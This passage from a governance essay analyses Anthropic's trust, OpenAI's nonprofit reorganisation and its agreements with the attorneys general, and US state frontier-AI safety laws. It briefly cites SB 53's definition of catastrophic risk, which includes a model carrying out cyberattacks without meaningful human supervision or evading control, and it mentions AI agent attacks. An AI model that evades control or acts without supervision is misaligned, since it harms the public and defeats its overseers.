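An empty board seat could help the founders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive could break a tied board vote before the share sale unless he had a conflict of interest. One of the trust's four seats was still empty in early October 2026 because the trustees had not replaced the software executive Jay Kreps, who resigned in May. If the rule on ties still applies and the nominating committee rejects every candidate for the seventh seat, Dario Amodei could break a tie among the six remaining directors over a launch.

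The trust also has a right to advance notice of some decisions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as opaque and says it can stop company decisions. But under the version of the certificate that loops studied, the trustees are entitled only to notice of these decisions, and they would have to persuade their directors to vote them down. Nobody at Anthropic outside the ordinary board has a power like the SSC's to halt a release.

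How well these bodies protect the mission depends on their members as well as their powers. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. At one point before the share sale, the only other trustees were Richard Fontaine, a foreign-policy specialist, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. In October 2026, the two members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher. The commentator thezvi concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People with these backgrounds may be very good at noticing that a chief executive is misleading them, but they are less likely to notice that a safety test measures the wrong thing.

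### Who can vote the trust away

The trust's powers are not permanent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the trust's designers, lists three ways to change the trust's terms. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. As a failsafe, a large enough majority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

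The required majority was to grow over time, as Anthropic's technology became more powerful and the company gained experience with the trust. Longterm Wiki (2026), a machine-written reference site, puts it at 75% of the voting power until November 2025, with an alternative route that required separate majorities of founders' and preferred stock. A press report gives the present figure as 85%. A rise to 85% would fit the designers' plan, so the figure is likely, but it is not certain because both numbers are second-hand. It is also unclear which classes of stock count towards the majority.

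If the threshold is 85%, outside investors cannot use the failsafe to remove the trust unless some of the founders join them, whether or not the founders' special share counts. If it counts, everyone else together has only 49.9% of the votes. If only Class A shares count, everyone else has 77.6%. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven founders holds about 3.2% of Class A after the sale, which adds up to 22.4%.

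The founders cannot reach 85% alone either. Their special share gives them 50.1% of the general vote, and their own Class A shares add about 1.6% each, for a total of 61.3%. Employees may be able to supply the other 23.7 percentage points. According to thezvi, who read the filing closely, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the employees' Class E shares exist for votes on special matters.

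Fried and Reiter's paper appeared in May 2026, before any of this was public and before Anthropic submitted its first, confidential filing at the start of June. They described the failsafe as a "kill switch" with which a supermajority of investors could dismiss the guardians, and they argued that it lowers the risk to investors but makes the trustees more likely to do too little. The first part of that account is now out of date, because the filing shows that public shareholders cannot use the switch without the founders, who may be able to use it without public support. The founders are investors in a sense, as each holds shares worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price, but they also manage the company that the trustees are supposed to watch. The failsafe now protects Anthropic's managers from the trustees at least as much as it protects outside investors.

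If the trust lost its share, Anthropic would still be a public benefit corporation. The company told investors that its directors would have to follow its public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock. The directors would then be bound only by the three-way balance.

### Is the trust too weak?

Critics worried about the failsafe long before the share sale. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, argued that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the majority that could change it. Some feared that Amazon and Google, which had both invested billions, might together hold enough stock to end the trust.

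That fear now looks mistaken, because Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which ordinarily carry no vote. The general objection is still strong, but it applies to the founders and staff. Trustees who know that the founders and staff can remove them have a reason to avoid any fight that would unite the two groups. The possibility of removal may affect what trustees do even if they never lose such a vote.

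The designers accepted this because they saw the failsafe as a safeguard for stockholders against the actions of the trustees. They described the trust as "a kind of modest experiment". Without a failsafe, five people who choose their own successors could direct one of the world's most valuable companies indefinitely, and nobody could correct them if they became careless, eccentric or corrupt. Ben & Jerry's shows that the danger is real. A supermajority is a reasonable compromise in principle, because it stops a bare majority of disappointed investors from removing trustees who have done their job.

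Whether 85% is a high enough barrier depends on who votes. Investors scattered around the world would find it very hard to reach, but colleagues in a crisis might reach it within days, as OpenAI's staff did when they signed their letter supporting Altman. Requiring several months between the vote and its taking effect would give people time to calm down and would do little harm in an ordinary disagreement.

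Enforcement has a similar gap. Under the trust agreement, the company can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but the public cannot. If the trustees stopped caring about safety, the people entitled to object would be those who profit most from faster growth.

The balance of power will shift when the founders leave. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the special share without paying for it. According to thezvi, the employees' Class E shares end with it. The trust would keep its right to choose directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest. The board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace everyone at once. Outside investors might then be able to reach the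 failsafe threshold by themselves, which would make Fried and Reiter's description accurate again.

For now, the trust protects the mission much better against Wall Street investors than against Anthropic's own leaders. The trustees can ignore a fund manager who wants the company to drop its safety tests. If the founders want to drop them and the staff agree, the trustees can object but probably cannot stop them.

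### What guardians change for staff who might leave

In the worked example, the staff's shares were worth 25 under growth and 17.5 under restraint, and a rival offered 20. A trustee can order restraint with more authority than an ordinary director but doesn't change these numbers, so the staff would still get more by leaving for the rival. Neither OpenAI's foundation nor Anthropic's trust has the say over pay it would need to make staff indifferent between growth and restraint, as the bonus shares did in the example.

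Guardians can still affect the decision indirectly. If they have a reputation for good judgement, employees may believe them when they say a model is dangerous, and some will therefore accept a loss. Guardians who explain themselves early, and who ask for weeks instead of years, also keep the losses from restraint small. The SSC's two requests for delay may have worked this way.

Anthropic's listing changes how much employees could lose from a safety decision and how easily they can afford to resign. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, and that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. An employee with $5 million in shares could therefore sell $500,000 worth at once and would have $4.5 million exposed to the share price for up to six months. A safety decision that cut the price during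 that time would cost her a lot. Afterwards she can sell whatever has vested, so the next such decision would cost her less and she would have less reason to fight it, but she could also afford to resign over anything she dislikes.

The Class E shares are a more original idea. According to thezvi, their votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. If two engineers each hold $10 million in stock, and one has pledged half while the other has pledged nothing, the first gets nearly all the votes. If restraint lowers the share price by 30%, she loses $1.5 million of her own money and her colleague loses $3 million. Anthropic has given the most say over special matters to the employees with the least to gain personally from growth. This only partly addresses the superstakeholder problem, because her charity also loses $1.5 million, and she may care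 about that just as much.

The same shares could make it easier for staff to defeat the trustees. OpenAI's employees had no votes in 2023, so they had to threaten to leave. If thezvi is right, Anthropic's employees could side with the founders and vote the trust out without leaving, needing a rival's offer or risking their shares. The trustees would also have less to bargain with than OpenAI's directors had, because the founders and staff would not need anyone to resign.

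## Charity law and the question of who can enforce a mission

Charity law lets a state attorney general, whom nobody at the company can remove, enforce a charity's mission. By contrast, founders and staff may be able to vote away the powers of Anthropic's trustees, and most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman resigned under pressure from employees. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used charity law to oppose a reorganisation that OpenAI's leaders had announced and its investors were counting on.

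### Why a charity's assets are tied to its purpose

The directors of a charity hold its assets for a purpose, not for themselves, so they can't convert it to another use and keep the profits, as the owners of a bakery could if they turned it into a bar. Donors gave money for that purpose, and the government gave up tax revenue to support it. The same restriction covers whatever the charity acquires later, including shares in a company it controls. If the charity closes, its remaining assets must go to a similar cause.

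Changing a charity's purpose is difficult. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that OpenAI would have to go to court and show grounds for a change. Her colleague Michael Dorff said it was "a very steep burden" to show that a mission is no longer viable. A charity founded to treat a disease that has since died out could probably do it, but not one that merely finds its mission expensive.

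A charity has no shareholders to watch its directors, and the people it is meant to help may not know it exists. American states therefore give the job to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere.

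Other people usually lack standing to sue. A donor no longer owns the money and has no say over its use unless the gift came with a condition. An employee's contract covers pay and duties and gives no rights over the charity's assets. A member of the public has the same interest in the mission as everyone else. If that interest were enough to sue, one person could take OpenAI to court for releasing its models too fast and another for releasing them too slowly, each claiming to enforce the mission. The rule protects charities from such conflicting lawsuits, but it makes enforcement depend on the priorities of one or two public offices.

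One exception is that a director can usually sue fellow directors, though a board that picks its own members is unlikely to pick someone who will. Another is that California's attorney general can let a private person, called a relator, sue in the state's name. The attorney general refused Elon Musk's application for that status, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), which the company filed in his lawsuit that April.

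### The plan of December 2024

By then OpenAI's nonprofit did little charitable work of its own. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year the for-profit arm began, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million. It was important because it controlled a company worth many thousands of times as much.

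Investors wanted that control to end, and they put deadlines in their contracts. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company became a more conventional business without profit caps. Obsolete reported that half of the $40 billion in the next round depended on a conversion by the end of 2025.

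OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to turn its for-profit arm into a PBC. The nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares and spend the proceeds on causes such as health, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October after hearing that a conversion was coming.

Some critics worried about how much the charity would receive, and a coalition that grew to about 50 California organisations petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate. In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. He may have wanted to derail the plan or make it more expensive, but his bid made it hard for OpenAI to value control at a much lower figure.

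A former employee told Obsolete that the price was the wrong question. The employee imagined a charity that existed to make nuclear technology benefit humanity and, in 1943, owned a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project, which was building the atomic bomb. The employee asked how much that charity should sell its stake for. Dorff agreed that no amount of money would let OpenAI's nonprofit pursue its mission better than keeping control would. A foundation with $100 billion could pay for a lot of safety research at universities, but it could not stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

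This objection is persuasive if the nonprofit can use its control. After November 2023 there was reason to doubt that it could, and a charity with only formal control might do more good with the money. Nobody argued this very openly, perhaps because OpenAI would have had to admit that its nonprofit no longer governed it. The company instead appointed a commission, including the labour leader Dolores Huerta, to advise on how the nonprofit should spend its future wealth. The former employee called this "pandering" to California.

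In May 2025 OpenAI reversed itself and said the nonprofit would stay in control of the new PBC. Jennings' office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. That account is plausible, because the attorneys general were the only critics with clear authority to challenge the whole plan on behalf of the charity. But officials have an incentive to claim credit, and Musk's lawsuit and the public campaign were also putting pressure on the company.

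The argument continued after the reversal. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the coalition's petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. The consumer group Public Citizen urged both attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. It argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

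Jennings hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the revised plan. On 28 October 2025 she and Bonta announced that they would not object, and OpenAI completed the reorganisation.

### What the nonprofit gave up and what it kept

The nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the cap. It now owns about a quarter of the company's shares, and the other shareholders' returns are no longer capped.

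Suppose, as a simplification, that the old caps had let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total, with the rest going to the nonprofit. If OpenAI produced returns of $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, while a 26% stake would bring it $130 billion. If OpenAI produced $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps but only $2.6 trillion from the stake. The two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same amount when returns are about $1.35 trillion. The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which narrows the gap when returns are very large.

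Most charities would be wise to accept this trade, since a share of a moderate success is worth more to them than a claim on a very unlikely one. OpenAI's nonprofit is unusual because its purpose concerns AGI, and a company that built AGI might well earn such sums. The cap would have limited investors' wealth and influence in that situation. Not For Private Gain makes this point, but concedes that the stake lets the nonprofit start spending sooner.

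The stake was worth $130 billion at the time of the deal. Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion in September 2026. A New York Times report from December, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), put it at $167 billion. These are all estimates because OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange.

The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The agreements preserved the SSC and added the safety-only clause. The company also needs the foundation's written approval for certain corporate actions, including selling material assets and, with an exception for acquisitions, creating new stock that can vote for directors.

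Under a less noticed term that could prove just as useful, the company must give the foundation, free of charge, whatever staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. On paper, the foundation could therefore demand a team of researchers to check the company's safety tests. Only a determined board would do so, because nearly all the foundation's directors also serve on the company's board, which would have to provide the researchers.

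### What the agreements say about time, notice and remedies

The California Attorney General's memorandum has no expiry date and can be ended only with the written consent of both sides. Several of its promises last only while the foundation holds its special shares in OpenAI, called Class N stock. The foundation's board may give up those shares. If it did, the foundation would lose its power to appoint directors and its right to approve a change of mission, even though the memorandum would remain in force.

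The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days begin only once the notice includes all the material facts. The state can hire experts to review the transaction, and the foundation must pay for them.

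Advance notice does not give an attorney general the power to veto a proposal. An attorney general who disliked one would have to persuade the foundation to drop it or ask a court to block it, and three weeks is not long to prepare a case against one of the world's most valuable companies. The right to hire experts at the foundation's expense also covers only these transactions, so the foundation would not have to pay for a specialist to investigate whether OpenAI had tested a model properly.

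The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco but sets no penalties. If OpenAI broke a promise, Attorney General Bonta could ask a judge to order the company to keep it. An order would work well for a missing report or an unfilled board seat, but it would do little about a model already released, because the release can't be undone. Bonta did reserve all his other legal rights. He also agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had told him the truth and left out nothing important, so if it had misled him, he could try to reopen the whole bargain.

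Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, with conditions that largely match California's. Both agreements require 21 days' notice of the main changes, but only California's covers moving the headquarters. Delaware would keep its authority after such a move anyway, because the nonprofit is incorporated there. Under both agreements, members of the public can read the memorandum and see if OpenAI breaks a promise, but only the attorney general has a contractual right to take the company to court over it.

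### The first year

Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record against 20 commitments in early September 2026. It rated five as "compliant" and eight as "presumed compliant", which in most cases meant that the group had seen no sign of a breach and had no way to check. The other seven were doubtful, partly met or not yet due. The group campaigned against the reorganisation, but it gave OpenAI credit where it found evidence. Its main finding may be that outsiders can verify little about whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments.

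| Commitment | What California's memorandum requires | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who serve only on the foundation's board | One besides the SSC's chair within a year | Met in September |
| Report on the mission | A public report at least once a year | None by early September |
| Independent majority on the company's board | The company's board judges who is independent | Disputed |
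| Staff and resources for the foundation | Free of charge, as reasonably needed | No public sign of staff to oversee the company |
| Meetings with the attorney general's office | Twice a year with a foundation committee, quarterly with company executives | No public record |

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He may observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote, so he is the second director who serves only the foundation. The memorandum refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, but even OpenAI's critics accept that his appointment meets the requirement.

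Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He can therefore question a technical report as most directors cannot, which partly answers the complaint that the SSC lacks expertise. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page published in October 2026, calls the appointment "the bare minimum" because nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. Both judgements are fair, since one expert may greatly improve the committee's questions without changing how the full board votes.

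The mission report was due around the end of October, a year after the reorganisation, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has published it. Even if it was on time, the report might contain little, because the memorandum requires it only to "demonstrate" progress and lets the company choose the contents. A description of OpenAI's medical grants and its number of users would probably meet that requirement. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain when the SSC has delayed a model, what the committee knew before the break-in at Hugging Face, and what staff it has.

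The rule on independent directors has a similar weakness, because the company's board decides which of its own members are independent. Altman is the only director who is also a manager, but two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the chairman, Bret Taylor, runs another company that does business with OpenAI, and Altman holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do. Many of the people who must put the mission first therefore have other reasons to want OpenAI to grow, though this doesn't prove that anyone voted for private gain.

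The foundation may also see its job as making grants rather than overseeing the company. At the Musk trial, Taylor described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". In March 2026 the foundation pledged to give away $1 billion over the next year. But its legal purpose concerns what OpenAI builds, and generous grants would not excuse it for neglecting the company.

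### If OpenAI sells shares to the public

On the day of the reorganisation, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Not For Private Gain cites reports that the listing could happen in 2027 or sooner.

No term of the California memorandum expires when the company lists its shares. The foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, not the size of its ordinary stake, so it could still choose every director if that stake fell from 26% to 15%. New shareholders could not get a vote on appointing directors without the foundation's written approval.

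The foundation's power to remove directors is less secure because the memorandum does not call it "sole", as it does the power to appoint them. Other shareholders may therefore have some power over removal. They could not choose a replacement, but the threat of removal might still influence a director. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive an offering.

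The greater danger is that the foundation agrees to a change. Bankers might argue that investors would pay 10% more for shares with a vote on the board. On a company worth $1 trillion, that would add $26 billion to a 26% stake, and directors could tell themselves that humanity would gain more from the money than from a power they rarely use. This would repeat the argument of December 2024, and the attorneys general would have to decide whether to fight it again, by which time millions of savers might own the shares.

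### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk gave OpenAI about $44 million. In his suit, he argued that he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, and that its conversion would betray its founding purpose. The alleged condition mattered legally because a donor who attached a condition to a gift can claim that the recipient broke a promise to him.

Twelve former employees supported him in April 2025 with an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented them. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and had helped recruit people who believed they would be working for humanity instead of shareholders. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, declared that the OpenAI Charter had served as "a smokescreen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent".

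The brief is good evidence that the mission mattered to some people when they chose where to work. Chan Loui thought OpenAI's early emails, which the lawsuit made public, showed that its founders chose a nonprofit largely to help with recruitment. The brief is weaker evidence of deceit, because founders can believe in a mission and also see that it attracts staff. Twelve former employees who were willing to go to court are not a fair sample of the workforce, but they show that employees can be willing to defend the mission. The law gave them no claim of their own, however much they had relied on the promise, so they could only support someone else's claim.

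On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's case because he had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its mission, whether the reorganisation was lawful, or whether a donor who sued in time could enforce a charitable purpose. On appeal, Musk would have to overcome the finding about timing before a court could reach any of those questions.

The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so the verdict does not prevent them from suing. California law also gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue for breach of a charitable trust. In 2025 Dorff said that only Musk's suit or the two attorneys general could enforce the mission, so unless an appeal revives the suit, only the attorneys general can still do so.

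The trial was still useful to them because it put OpenAI's leaders under oath and produced the testimony about the SSC's two requests for delay, as well as details of Altman's investments. A public enforcer may later use evidence from a private suit, even if the plaintiff lost.

### Can two state offices police OpenAI?

The case for relying on attorneys general is that they got more than anyone else did. Employees, donors and nonprofit groups all objected to OpenAI's December 2024 plan, but only the attorneys general obtained signed conditions. They could see confidential documents and negotiate for the public as a whole. Chan Loui pointed out that they also had no deadline for a decision, while OpenAI stood to lose billions of dollars if it missed its investors' deadlines.

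That advantage largely disappeared when the deal closed. In 2025, OpenAI needed something from the attorneys general and had to disclose its plans to get it. But it doesn't need anyone's permission to start a training run or shorten a test, and the attorneys general may not find out about either. The memorandum provides for regular meetings with them, but officials have to know what to ask. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics saw many gaps in the agreement.

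There is some evidence that the state struggles to get the information it needs. After the attack on Hugging Face, Bonta's office subpoenaed documents from OpenAI. The state later complained that the company had answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and no court has tested either account. But if the state's lawyers are right, a year of scheduled meetings had not given them a reliable view of the company's safety practices.

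Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, told Fortune that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. He is right if one looks only at the purpose clause, but the agreements partly make up for the omission by naming safety and security. Jennings' office also describes the mission as including the "safe development" of AGI. An attorney general could use both the agreements and that description in court.

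Political will is harder to judge. California has a lot to lose from a conflict with its AI companies. The industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The memorandum praises OpenAI for creating jobs, and its first condition is that the headquarters stay in California. Bonta listed that promise among his achievements in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), although it may be good for Californians without obviously benefiting humanity as a whole.

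Yet Bonta sued both the foundation and the company in November 2026, which suggests that his office is not afraid of them. The heading of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not its charity law. State lawyers have long experience proving that a business misled the public, and a breach of the safety-only clause would be much harder to prove.

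The attorneys general are good at stopping a large, visible transaction but poorly equipped to supervise an AI laboratory from week to week. The first ability matters a lot, because without it the nonprofit would probably have lost control in 2025. Supervision would require engineers with access to OpenAI's systems, and neither agreement provides for them. Both attorneys general are also elected, so their successors could lose interest in the agreements without cancelling them.

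The events of 2025 also bear on the claim that staff can defeat any governing document by leaving. OpenAI's employees could make directors resign in 2023 because the directors needed them. They could not put the same pressure on Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings, who would have kept their offices even if every researcher had gone to Microsoft. But the attorneys general did not ask staff for much. The profit cap was lifted for employees with stakes in the company, as it was for everyone else, and the nonprofit's control did not cost them anything that year. If a state demanded restraint that cut the value of their shares by a third, staff could still leave.

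### Companies that were never charities

None of this is available against Anthropic, because its founders set it up as a for-profit company and its backers bought shares instead of making gifts. It has a public purpose but no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. If its directors and stockholders voted to drop that purpose, they would not have to convince a court that the mission was no longer viable.

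A founder could choose this kind of supervision by giving control of a company to a charity. The gift would have to come early, before investors had bought the right to object, and the founder could not take it back. OpenAI's experience makes founders less likely to do this. Its leaders spent more than a year negotiating with two states for permission to reorganise, and still have to report to them. Anyone starting an AI company today can avoid this by registering an ordinary corporation or a PBC.

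Charity law therefore binds one leading developer because its founders set it up as a charity in 2015, when they expected donations to fund it. To restrain the others, a state has to use laws that apply regardless of how a company's founders set it up.

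## Regulation that applies to every developer

A charter binds only the company that adopts it. Researchers who dislike OpenAI's safety-only clause can move to a rival that has no such clause. If a law imposed the same limits on every AI developer, researchers could not escape them by changing employers, which could weaken their threat to leave.

### How a common rule lowers a rival's offer

In the worked example, the staff's shares were worth 17.5 under restraint, and a rival offered 20 to hire the whole team. The rival could offer that much because it planned to grow fast. Suppose a new law requires the rival to show the same restraint, and this cuts the value of the team's work by 30%, as it does at the first company. The rival's offer then falls to 14, which is less than the staff's shares are worth if they stay, so the board can order restraint without losing them.

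A richer rival that would have paid 30 would now pay 21 and still hire the team, but the staff would work under the same limits after the move.

The law doesn't have to be as strict as the board. The staff's threat to leave fails once the rival's offer drops below 17.5, which happens when the law costs the rival more than 12.5%. If the law costs the rival only 10%, the offer is 18, and the staff will accept any restraint that leaves their company worth more than 72, compared with 80 without the law. This milder law lets a cautious board impose somewhat more restraint, but the board would still lose its staff if it insisted on restraint that left the company worth 70.

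This assumes that the rival was already offering about as much as the team was worth to it, which is likely when several companies are bidding for the same people. If there were only one bidder, and the team were worth 40 to it under growth and 28 under restraint, it could keep offering 20 whether or not the law required restraint.

### Rivals outside the law

The argument also depends on the law covering every employer that could hire the team. Only some U.S. states have passed such laws. Utah considered one in 2026 for developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), White House officials called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's leader, and the bill died in the Senate.

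A developer would gain little by moving to Utah to avoid New York's and California's safety laws. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a company that trains its models in Utah and sells them to New Yorkers has to comply. California's law defines developers by computing power and revenue, regardless of location, though a court would probably look for some connection with California. Few companies would give up their customers in both states to avoid a safety law.

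New companies are a more serious gap. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A team could leave an existing developer, raise $2 billion as Thinking Machines Lab did, and train a leading model before it had sold anything. It would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework, which explains how a developer tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The act's section on fines also covers only developers above the revenue threshold.

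The legislature wanted to spare small companies the cost of compliance. But a start-up with low sales can still build a dangerous model, and a team that objected to restraint might move to one that is well funded.

A state can't regulate foreign rivals as easily, but staff would also find it harder to join them. Suppose the staff would need 3 in compensation for moving their families abroad. A foreign offer of 20 would then be worth only 17 to them, and they would stay. An offer of 25 would still persuade them to leave, and a government that wanted its own AI industry might pay for it. The employer would also need enough chips, which American export controls make harder to get in China. A few well-paid researchers could move more easily than 700 people, so a foreign offer threatens a board less than Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

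### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the oldest of the laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning.

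A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside testers, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using models internally. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

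The act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

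New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern, but they give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to evaluate large developers. That could give the state a permanent staff whose job is to monitor these companies, which the attorneys general lack in their dealings with OpenAI.

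Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including passages the company has redacted from its public documents.

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. Under SB 813, the state will set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with recognised expertise in AI risk. Developers may pay these organisations at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed the state's standards will count as evidence but will not decide the case. The California State Senate calls the framework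 voluntary in a press release.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. If they break the rules, the state can remove them from the register and refer the matter to the attorney general.

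| Law | Main requirement | Who must comply | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Frontier developers, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols, report incidents | Frontier developers, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
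| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, hire an outside auditor | Frontier developers, with audits for those above $500 million in revenue | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Meet the state's criteria for verification organisations | Auditors who want the state's designation | Suspension or loss of the designation | January 2027, criteria due by January 2028 |
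| California AB 1405 | Register and stay independent | Anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law | Removal from the register, referral to the attorney general | Registration from January 2029 |

Of the three state laws on developers, only SB 53 is already in force. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the fines.

### Fines that a large company can afford

A developer that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for a single violation, in less than 18 hours. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that amount in about 11 minutes, and the $3 million maximum in New York and Illinois in roughly half an hour. In the disputed release example, a three-month delay cost the company $1 billion in profit. If a framework required the delay and the company released the model anyway, it could pay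 California's maximum for a single violation and keep $999 million.

One bad release might involve several violations, such as a skipped test, a false public statement and an unreported incident. In California, even 20 violations would bring at most $20 million in fines. Fines of that size deter developers mainly through the publicity and lawyers' questions that come with them.

The European Union's AI Act is much tougher. The European Commission can fine a company that offers a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the maximum for a repeat violation in Illinois. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A company can avoid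 these powers by not offering the model in Europe, but it would give up a large market.

### Enforcing a promise about conduct

To prove that OpenAI's directors broke their safety-only clause, an attorney general would have to show what influenced their votes. SB 53 doesn't require this. Suppose a developer's framework promises outside testers three weeks with every new model, and the company's records show that they got only one week. The company has failed to follow its framework, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was thinking about profit or that a director, rather than a junior engineer, cut the test short.

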